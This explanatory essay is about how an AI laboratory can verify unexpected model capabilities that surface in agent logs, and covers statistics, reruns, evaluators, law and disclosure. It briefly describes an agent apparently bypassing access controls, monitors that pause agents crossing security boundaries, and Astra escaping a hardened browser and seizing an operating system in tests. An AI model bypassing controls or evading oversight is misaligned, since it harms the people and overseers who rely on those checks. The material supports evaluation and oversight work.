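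Long agent runs particularly need outside checks. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool for reading long transcripts and try it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent and its subagents wrote a machine-learning paper. They looked up the agent-written paper's references in three scholarly registries and couldn't confirm 18 of the 46. For a paper that people had written on the same problem, they couldn't confirm 4 of 69. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but somebody has to look it up to find out.

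The record may also be wrong about what a subagent did, because Transect by default labels a subagent by what the main agent asked it to do. If the main agent asks a subagent to verify a table and the subagent only counts the rows, a summary could still report that the agent verified the table.

### The choices an analyst makes

The laboratory may want a model judge to find where in each session the model worked out the record length, and to check whether the engineer had already hinted at it. An analyst has to choose the judge, the categories, whether to label single tool calls or longer stretches, and how to combine the labels. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a series of such choices, each easy to defend, can add up to a finding that nobody can reproduce. For example, an analyst who hopes the model worked alone could keep narrowing the definition of "hint" until hardly any session contained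 one.

In their example, the judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. The judge was fairly consistent, but it could have made the same mistake five times. Only two outputs received the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have rarely come up with ideas, or the judge may have put outputs containing ideas in other categories, since it could give each output only one main label.

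If the analyst doesn't choose which attempts to read, Transect selects the earliest successful one, if there is one. This default is risky for anyone studying capabilities, because reading that attempt helps explain how an agent succeeded but not how often it does.

The laboratory can limit these problems by drafting its categories on two of the sessions and then applying them unchanged to the other 18. A person should label some of the same sessions without seeing the judge's answers. Pilditch and colleagues describe their analysis as descriptive rather than confirmatory, and the same is true of any reading of the 20 sessions, even a careful one.

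### Ordinary explanations

| Explanation | How it could produce a file-format session | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer already existed | The model saw the format in training, or found a description online or a decoder in the company's code | Search for the format, then try new ones |
| The user supplied the key step | The engineer mentioned that each record was 48 bytes long | Rerun without the hint |
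| A tool did the work | A software library recognised the file's header | Rerun without the library |
| Luck | The model guessed right once after many failed sessions | Count the failures and rerun |

*PAL* (2022) includes an early test of what a tool contributes. In PAL, a model writes a Python program to solve a maths problem, and Python runs the program to get the answer. The researchers also had the model write the program and then give the answer itself, without running the program.

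A model can have a capability even if it needs a tool to use it. Engineers have Python, so a model that can decode files only with Python can still decode them under realistic conditions. But if a library recognised the format and returned the table, the result is evidence of the library's capability rather than the model's.

It is often hardest to rule out that the answer already existed, as OpenAI's staff discovered in public.

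### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site in October 2025 and noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to be unsolved. Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open. It found published solutions to ten in total.

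Sellke posted that these problems had been "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

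The solutions were real, but the claim about who had found them was wrong. This could be discovered without an experiment because GPT-5's answers were references to other people's papers.

GPT-5 had still shown an impressive and valuable ability to search the literature. OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that the solution to problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and that most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that solved problem 515 did not mention Erdős or the problem. Likewise, if the invented laboratory learns that its model found an obscure manual for the file format, it should record that the model is good at finding manuals.

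The same OpenAI paper includes a case that was much harder to catch, because the model cited no source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that they had wondered about for years. After several wrong arguments and a challenge from them, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They found the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new session, it named Alon's paper.

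A laboratory should copy that last step and ask the model, in a new session with web search, what it knows about the file format. If the model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no information about the format exists. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that screened 700 problems marked as open and addressed 13 of them, eight of which already had solutions in print.

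Even the person who sets a problem can forget that an answer exists. First Proof, a challenge for AI models, used results that mathematicians had proved but not published. Its organisers checked in advance that models couldn't already give the answers. But Scientific American reports that a partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of the mathematician who set it.

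These mistakes don't reveal a limit on what AI can do. Physics World reports that in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, after an amateur gave it only the problem statement, and that OpenAI used AI to disprove Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs. Such a proof establishes that an answer is correct, but somebody still has to find out whether it is new.

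### Running the session again

The laboratory next reruns the same model version with the same files, starting either from the first message alone or from a saved point just before the key step. It can't replay the rest of the conversation exactly, because the engineer was responding to what the model wrote the first time. A message such as "yes, try reversing the bytes" would give away the answer if the model hadn't yet suggested it in the rerun.

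Suppose the model succeeds in 7 of 10 reruns. Luck is then a very poor explanation, because if the model's true success rate on this file were 10%, the chance of 7 or more successes would be about 9 in a million.

The 70% success rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 10 reruns. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 35%, the model would succeed 7 or more times in about 2.5% of such experiments, and 7 or fewer successes would be equally rare if the true rate were 93%. With 70 successes in 100 reruns, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%, but the estimate would still apply only to this one file.

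The estimate must exclude the session that prompted the reruns. The laboratory noticed that session because it succeeded, so it was certain to be a success whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 5%, ten reruns will produce half a success on average, which gives the right estimate. Adding the original session raises the average estimate to 1.5 out of 11, or 14%. Adding all 20 flagged sessions raises it to 20.5 out of 30, or 68%.

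Failing every rerun doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten reruns in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures show only that the ability is unreliable or absent.

After the unchanged reruns, the laboratory removes the hints. Suppose the engineer's first message mentioned the 48-byte records, and the model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs with that remark but only 3 of 10 without it. A gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if the hint made no difference. If the counts were 28 of 40 and 12 of 40, that probability would be below one in a thousand. The laboratory should therefore run more sessions before it credits the success to either the engineer or the model.

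### Writing tasks the model can't have seen

A program can generate new file formats by randomly choosing the record length, byte order, field types and header. It writes files in these formats and keeps the correct tables for comparison. Because the formats are new, the model can't have learned them in training or found a manual, although they may still resemble common formats.

Models can also help write test tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model act as a "scientist" that tests another. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task in Python, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the other model solves the task, adjusts the difficulty, and discards tasks that are too similar to existing ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced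 1,330 tasks for about 10 cents each. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

The scoring was much less reliable than the writing. Its F1 score against human judgements was 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 that a scorer would have achieved by accepting every answer, because people considered about 79% of GPT-4o's answers correct. It accepted about four in five of the answers that people considered wrong, and it agreed with people least on the hardest tasks, where a surprising capability would show up.

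A model may get a new-looking task right by remembering the answer to a familiar one. One success that Lu and colleagues highlight is GPT-4o's solution to a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. They couldn't find this variant online. But GPT-4o's answer, that the German keeps the fish, is also the answer to the well-known version, so the model may have remembered it.

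Decoding file formats avoids the scoring problem because a program can compare the model's table with the correct one. The laboratory should still write down the rules before any model tries the task. For example, a file might count as decoded only if every field is right in 1,000 records, with each model allowed one attempt of up to two hours and giving up counted as failure. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to accept a table with one wrong column because the rest looks right.

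The laboratory should also finish the set of formats before testing, because adjusting the difficulty to one model makes comparisons with others unfair. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama3-8B, which did considerably worse on multi-step reasoning. They note that some tasks may have been far too hard for it because the scientist model had tailored them to GPT-4o.

The invented laboratory's results might look like this:

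| Who tried | Files decoded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New model, plain request | 31 of 50 | 47% to 75% |
| Last year's model, same request and tools | 4 of 50 | 2% to 19% |
| Specialists, up to four hours per file | 18 of 25, drawn at random from the 50 | 51% to 88% |

The new model is clearly better than last year's. It may be better or worse than the human specialists, since the intervals overlap heavily. The comparison with specialists is worth paying for because a problem can go unsolved for a long time without being difficult. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that an Erdős problem may have been open for 50 years because hardly anyone tried it. Similarly, a file that nobody at the company had ever decoded could be one that hardly anyone had tried to decode.

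### Arithmetic in a text adventure

So far, the laboratory has tested the model with one plain request, which may greatly understate what it can do. The best-known example is from July 2020, when early users of GPT-3, including players of the text adventure AI Dungeon, which ran on it, noticed that it failed at most simple problems such as multiplication if they asked for the answer directly. They could get it to solve these problems by writing a scene in which a character worked through them step by step, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*.

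At that stage the observation was still unconfirmed. The 2020 post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers in steps. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless answer. The author replied that the reader had probably given up too quickly, and that people could teach GPT-3 by responding to it. Another commenter suspected that the most popular examples would be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human was doing.

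*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Each prompt contained eight solved examples followed by a problem. Adding written reasoning to the answers in those examples raised GPT-3's score from 15.6% to 46.9% and that of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The examples were the same for every problem, so nobody could have tailored them to give away the key step in a particular problem.

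They also tested other explanations, using a weaker Google model called LaMDA:

| What the examples contained | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

Having the model write dots instead of reasoning gave it extra computation but didn't help. Putting the reasoning after the answer, to check whether the examples were merely reminding the model of relevant knowledge, didn't help either. Two other co-authors independently wrote reasoning for the examples, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with theirs, so the effect didn't depend on one person's style. The researchers also read 50 correct answers and found sound reasoning behind 48, so luck explained few of them.

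In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt and added only "Let's think step by step". A GPT-3 model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

Their results also show that a small scoring choice can create an apparent discovery. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 12.7% without step-by-step reasoning and 54.8% with it. But when the researchers used a different phrase to draw out the final answer, the gain disappeared, and the model scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it.

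In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that the first of these papers appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and concludes that a public model had been much more capable than people thought. That is probably right, but the papers can't show how much more capable, because the GPT-3 model they tested was text-davinci-002, a later version than the 2020 model. Its training data ran to June 2021, when users had been discussing the trick for almost a year.

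### Finding the upper limit

Step-by-step reasoning also widened the gap between the largest and smallest versions of PaLM on GSM8K. The largest led by 13 percentage points with answer-only examples and by 53 with reasoning, because the smallest didn't improve. If the invented laboratory tests only a plain request, it could similarly underestimate how much better the new model is than the old one.

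To look for the upper limit of the capability, the laboratory varies the prompt, the tools and the time allowed. It should ask several people to write prompts. Wei and colleagues describe trying to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried hard but couldn't write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that got the model to do the task perfectly.

When the laboratory tries many prompts, the best score is partly luck. If ten prompts all had a true success rate of 62%, the best score on a set of 50 files would average about 73%. The laboratory should therefore choose its prompt on practice formats and measure it on new ones. Suppose the chosen prompt tells the model to list several possible structures and test each against the whole file, and the laboratory also allows eight hours instead of two. If the model then decodes 43 of 50 new files, its success rate under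 good conditions is probably between 73% and 94%. The laboratory should put the same effort into testing the older model before reporting how much better the new one is.

### Having someone else repeat it

The last step is to give the written claim, the saved model and the scoring rules to someone who had no part in the discovery. This person should create new formats with their own program, because the original team's program may have made all its formats easy in the same way. Someone who would enjoy proving the team wrong is a good choice. In the Erdős case, Bloom knew what the website's labels meant and so could correct the claim at once.

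The second tester should start with the team's best prompt and then try others. If the tests fail with a different prompt, the cause may be the prompt rather than a missing capability, as with the AI Dungeon reader who pasted in one line and gave up.

If the second tester gets 27 successes in 40 with the team's prompt, the laboratory can record a confirmed finding, along with the model version, tools, time limit and success rates. If the tester gets only 5, the laboratory needs to compare the two sets of formats. The team's program may have given every record in a file the same length, while the tester's let the length vary. If so, the laboratory has confirmed a narrower ability, which is to decode files with fixed-length records. The engineers' original file, with its pattern repeating every 48 bytes, was a file of this kind.

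## Using internal evidence in safety decisions

Confirming a finding can take weeks, and some decisions must be made sooner. How much evidence a laboratory needs depends on what it wants to do. One suspicious session may justify cutting a model off from the company's network for three days, but it isn't enough to tell the public that the model can break into computers.

### Who hears about a signal

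The people who read flagged sessions are the first to learn of signs of an unexpected capability. They should tell more people as the evidence gets stronger, and do it faster if the capability could be dangerous.

| State of the evidence | Who should know | What the laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|
| A program has flagged some sessions | The few people authorised to read them | Save the records and look for ordinary explanations |
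| A reader has found no ordinary explanation | The testers, and the security team if the ability could help an attacker | Rerun the sessions, and briefly restrict the model if the ability is dangerous |
| The model succeeds on new tasks | The head of safety and the people preparing the release | Add a formal evaluation, strengthen safeguards or delay the release |
| A second tester gets the same result | Senior management, and the board or the government if the danger is serious | Announce the ability, with its success rates and conditions |

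The file-format sessions could go through these rows in order, because nobody is harmed while testers write new formats. If the model seems to have bypassed the company's own access controls, the person reading the logs should tell the head of safety the same day, even if it happened in only one session.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for responding to dangerous behaviour by the company's agents. If automated monitors find that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule makes sense for a short list of dangerous abilities, but it would be a bad rule for surprising abilities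 in general, since most flags are false and most abilities are harmless.

### How much evidence a precaution needs

The laboratory should take a precaution if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds its cost. If *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the average harm the precaution would prevent in that case, and *C* is the precaution's cost, then the laboratory should act when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

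Suppose a flagged session suggests that the model can get past access controls. Cutting the model off from the internal network for three days while testers investigate would cost $20,000 in delayed work, and would prevent $1 million of harm on average if the ability were real. The laboratory should then restrict the model if the probability that the ability is real exceeds 2%. With the error rates assumed earlier for the invented laboratory, 1.6% of sessions caught by the first flag are real cases, which is just below that threshold. If a second judge agrees, the share rises to at least 9%, which is enough to justify the restriction, although about nine in ten such restrictions could prove unnecessary.

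If the same restriction stayed in place for a year because everyone forgot to lift it, it would cost about $2.4 million, more than the harm it could prevent even if the ability were certainly real. The laboratory should therefore give each restriction an end date and make one person responsible for reviewing it.

Public claims are hard to take back. Kevin Weil's post about ten "unsolved" Erdős problems was soon deleted, but the press still covered the mistake. Waiting a few weeks for a second tester usually does the public no harm, so a developer should normally announce only confirmed findings. If people need to protect themselves sooner, the developer can make a weaker claim, for example that it can't rule the ability out. But nobody can rule out an ability they haven't tested for, so people learn little from this claim unless the developer also describes its evidence.

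### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI made a claim of this weaker kind on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

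The company immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also limited the model's network and tool access and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments as its evidence. It did not mention anything staff had noticed in everyday use. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, though the timing could suggest a link. When the company wrote on 18 August of "preliminary evidence" about Astra, it listed the break-in as a separate development.

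However, OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, applied to its latest models generally. The evidence about Astra therefore doesn't account for the whole slowdown.

By 1 September, OpenAI had gone from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion that Astra was at the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the extra evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In this test, Astra did far better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments,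 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI therefore restricted Astra first and spent the next 25 days confirming the finding on new tasks. The precautions were reversible, and OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Several strong test results justify such precautions much more easily than a single odd session would, especially when the possible harm is so large.

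### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Developers also make decisions based on what a model can't do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR published its criticisms in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

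The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, even though those beliefs call for very different precautions.

Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that these five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of these conversations. Questioning only the people whose answers are worrying can bias a result even if no one pressures them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this person as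 a "no".

The wording could also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Employees saw the safety level at stake in the survey's title, read in its opening that their answers would help to rule that level in or out, and then came to a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems, and was more concerned about the coarse answers and about calibration, meaning whether events that people call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Its own experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it doubted even more that they could judge the upper limit of a model they had barely used.

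METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Automating a whole field would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports is good evidence that it hadn't happened. A lack of reports would be poor evidence for ruling out something less noticeable, such as a customer using the model to decode an unusual file.

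### What surveys and logs can each show

METR also ran its own survey, asking 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI affected their work. At the median, they reported working 3 times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR expects such a gap because people use AI for quick jobs that don't matter much, such as building a dashboard.

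Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

Logs can mislead too, because they may not measure what the laboratory wants to know. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and that agents don't take more lines to do the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

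A survey can miss a rare ability if it leaves out the few people who have seen it. If the invented laboratory surveyed 16 of its 3,000 staff at random, the chance of including any of the four who ran the file-format sessions would be about 2%. If it surveyed 130, the size of a Slack poll that Anthropic reported for its Mythos model, the chance would be about 16%.

Asking everyone takes little effort, and the answers don't have to be percentages. METR asked its participants which AI capabilities had impressed them most. If an engineer mentions an undocumented file in response to such a question, a reader can find the session, with the engineer's permission, and check what the model did. A survey and a log are much more useful together than either alone, because the engineer knows what was surprising and the log contains details the engineer has forgotten.

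### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its public risk report for August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under double, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above double plausible.

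METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is less than two, so the public wording was technically accurate. But METR suggested "roughly two", which would have given readers a much better idea of the evidence.

METR then examined the evidence in far more depth than outsiders usually can. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use.

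METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

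Readers can't check most of the case for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

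METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

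It is reasonable for a company to adopt extra safeguards when the evidence that it has crossed a threshold is still uncertain. If it waits until it is sure, it will usually adopt them late.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company that holds all the logs can choose which ones outsiders see, so an evaluator may have to take a lot on trust. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. None of this evidence would have revealed an ability that had appeared only in the sessions of four engineers.

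In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have on-site inspectors. AI companies have tried embedding evaluators on a small scale. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

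Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on monitoring, security and alignment, but hope evaluators will later also look for "unknown unknowns". In the invented laboratory, an evaluator could reopen a random sample of the signals that staff had dismissed, or add made-up file-format sessions to the logs and see whether anyone noticed them.

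Companies have several reasons to object to on-site evaluators, including that evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a cooling-off period in their contracts. They also argue that giving evaluators access to sensitive systems is safer on site than remotely. This seems right, but a company worried about leaks may prefer to give no access at all.

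A company may also fear that evaluators' findings will lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit. Agreed procedures for publishing and redacting findings would help, but evaluators are useful only if they can find things that embarrass the company. Working with evaluators also takes up employees' time, though standard contracts and a dedicated contact person could reduce the amount needed.

The scale of the logs is a problem for outsiders too. At OpenAI, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A few outside evaluators reviewing 200,000 sessions a week would need the same kinds of flags and model judges as the company. They would have to test these tools separately to avoid missing the same things the company misses.

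Charnock and colleagues propose that companies be allowed to redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad, and that evaluators state whether the redactions mattered. METR could already state this in its November assessment, but most of its best evidence remained secret. One solution is to show the full evidence to a few people with legal authority to see it. Kelsey Piper, who discovered that Claude could identify her writing, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

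### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply, adds monitoring after release through methods such as user feedback and bug bounties. Companies that sign it must also update their safety report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for its safety no longer holds. If staff discovered a dangerous ability in a released model, this could easily provide such grounds.

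It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only the company's staff use. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under one of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, purely internal use doesn't normally count as putting a model on the market unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development, but a company could argue that a model it never intends to release falls outside these rules.

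California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

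Evidence like OpenAI's about Astra would probably belong in such an assessment, but the file-format sessions clearly would not. Neither law requires a company to search its staff's transcripts for abilities it doesn't know about. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. An auditor could find that a company followed all its own procedures and still had no way of noticing a new ability.

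### Announcing a dangerous ability

A company that confirms a dangerous ability has to decide how much to reveal. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could publish the details because neither attack affected any system in use.

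The next findings did affect systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. As with Astra, the evidence came from tests, in this case of unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but didn't identify the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

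Withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to copy the work, but it also leaves everyone else unsure what is at risk. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate statement the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners couldn't tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected.

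The companies did tell people how to protect themselves. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, and a bank can start the same move without knowing which algorithm is weak. The announcement is therefore useful even though outsiders can't check the finding. The companies' costly change of plans is also some evidence that they believe it.

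The companies have reasons to keep looking for such weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week against slowing legitimate research, because slowing it wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her argument, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Both have unusually strong models, so others may take longer to catch up. That delay helps defenders only if they know they need to hurry, and they wouldn't know if nobody had looked.
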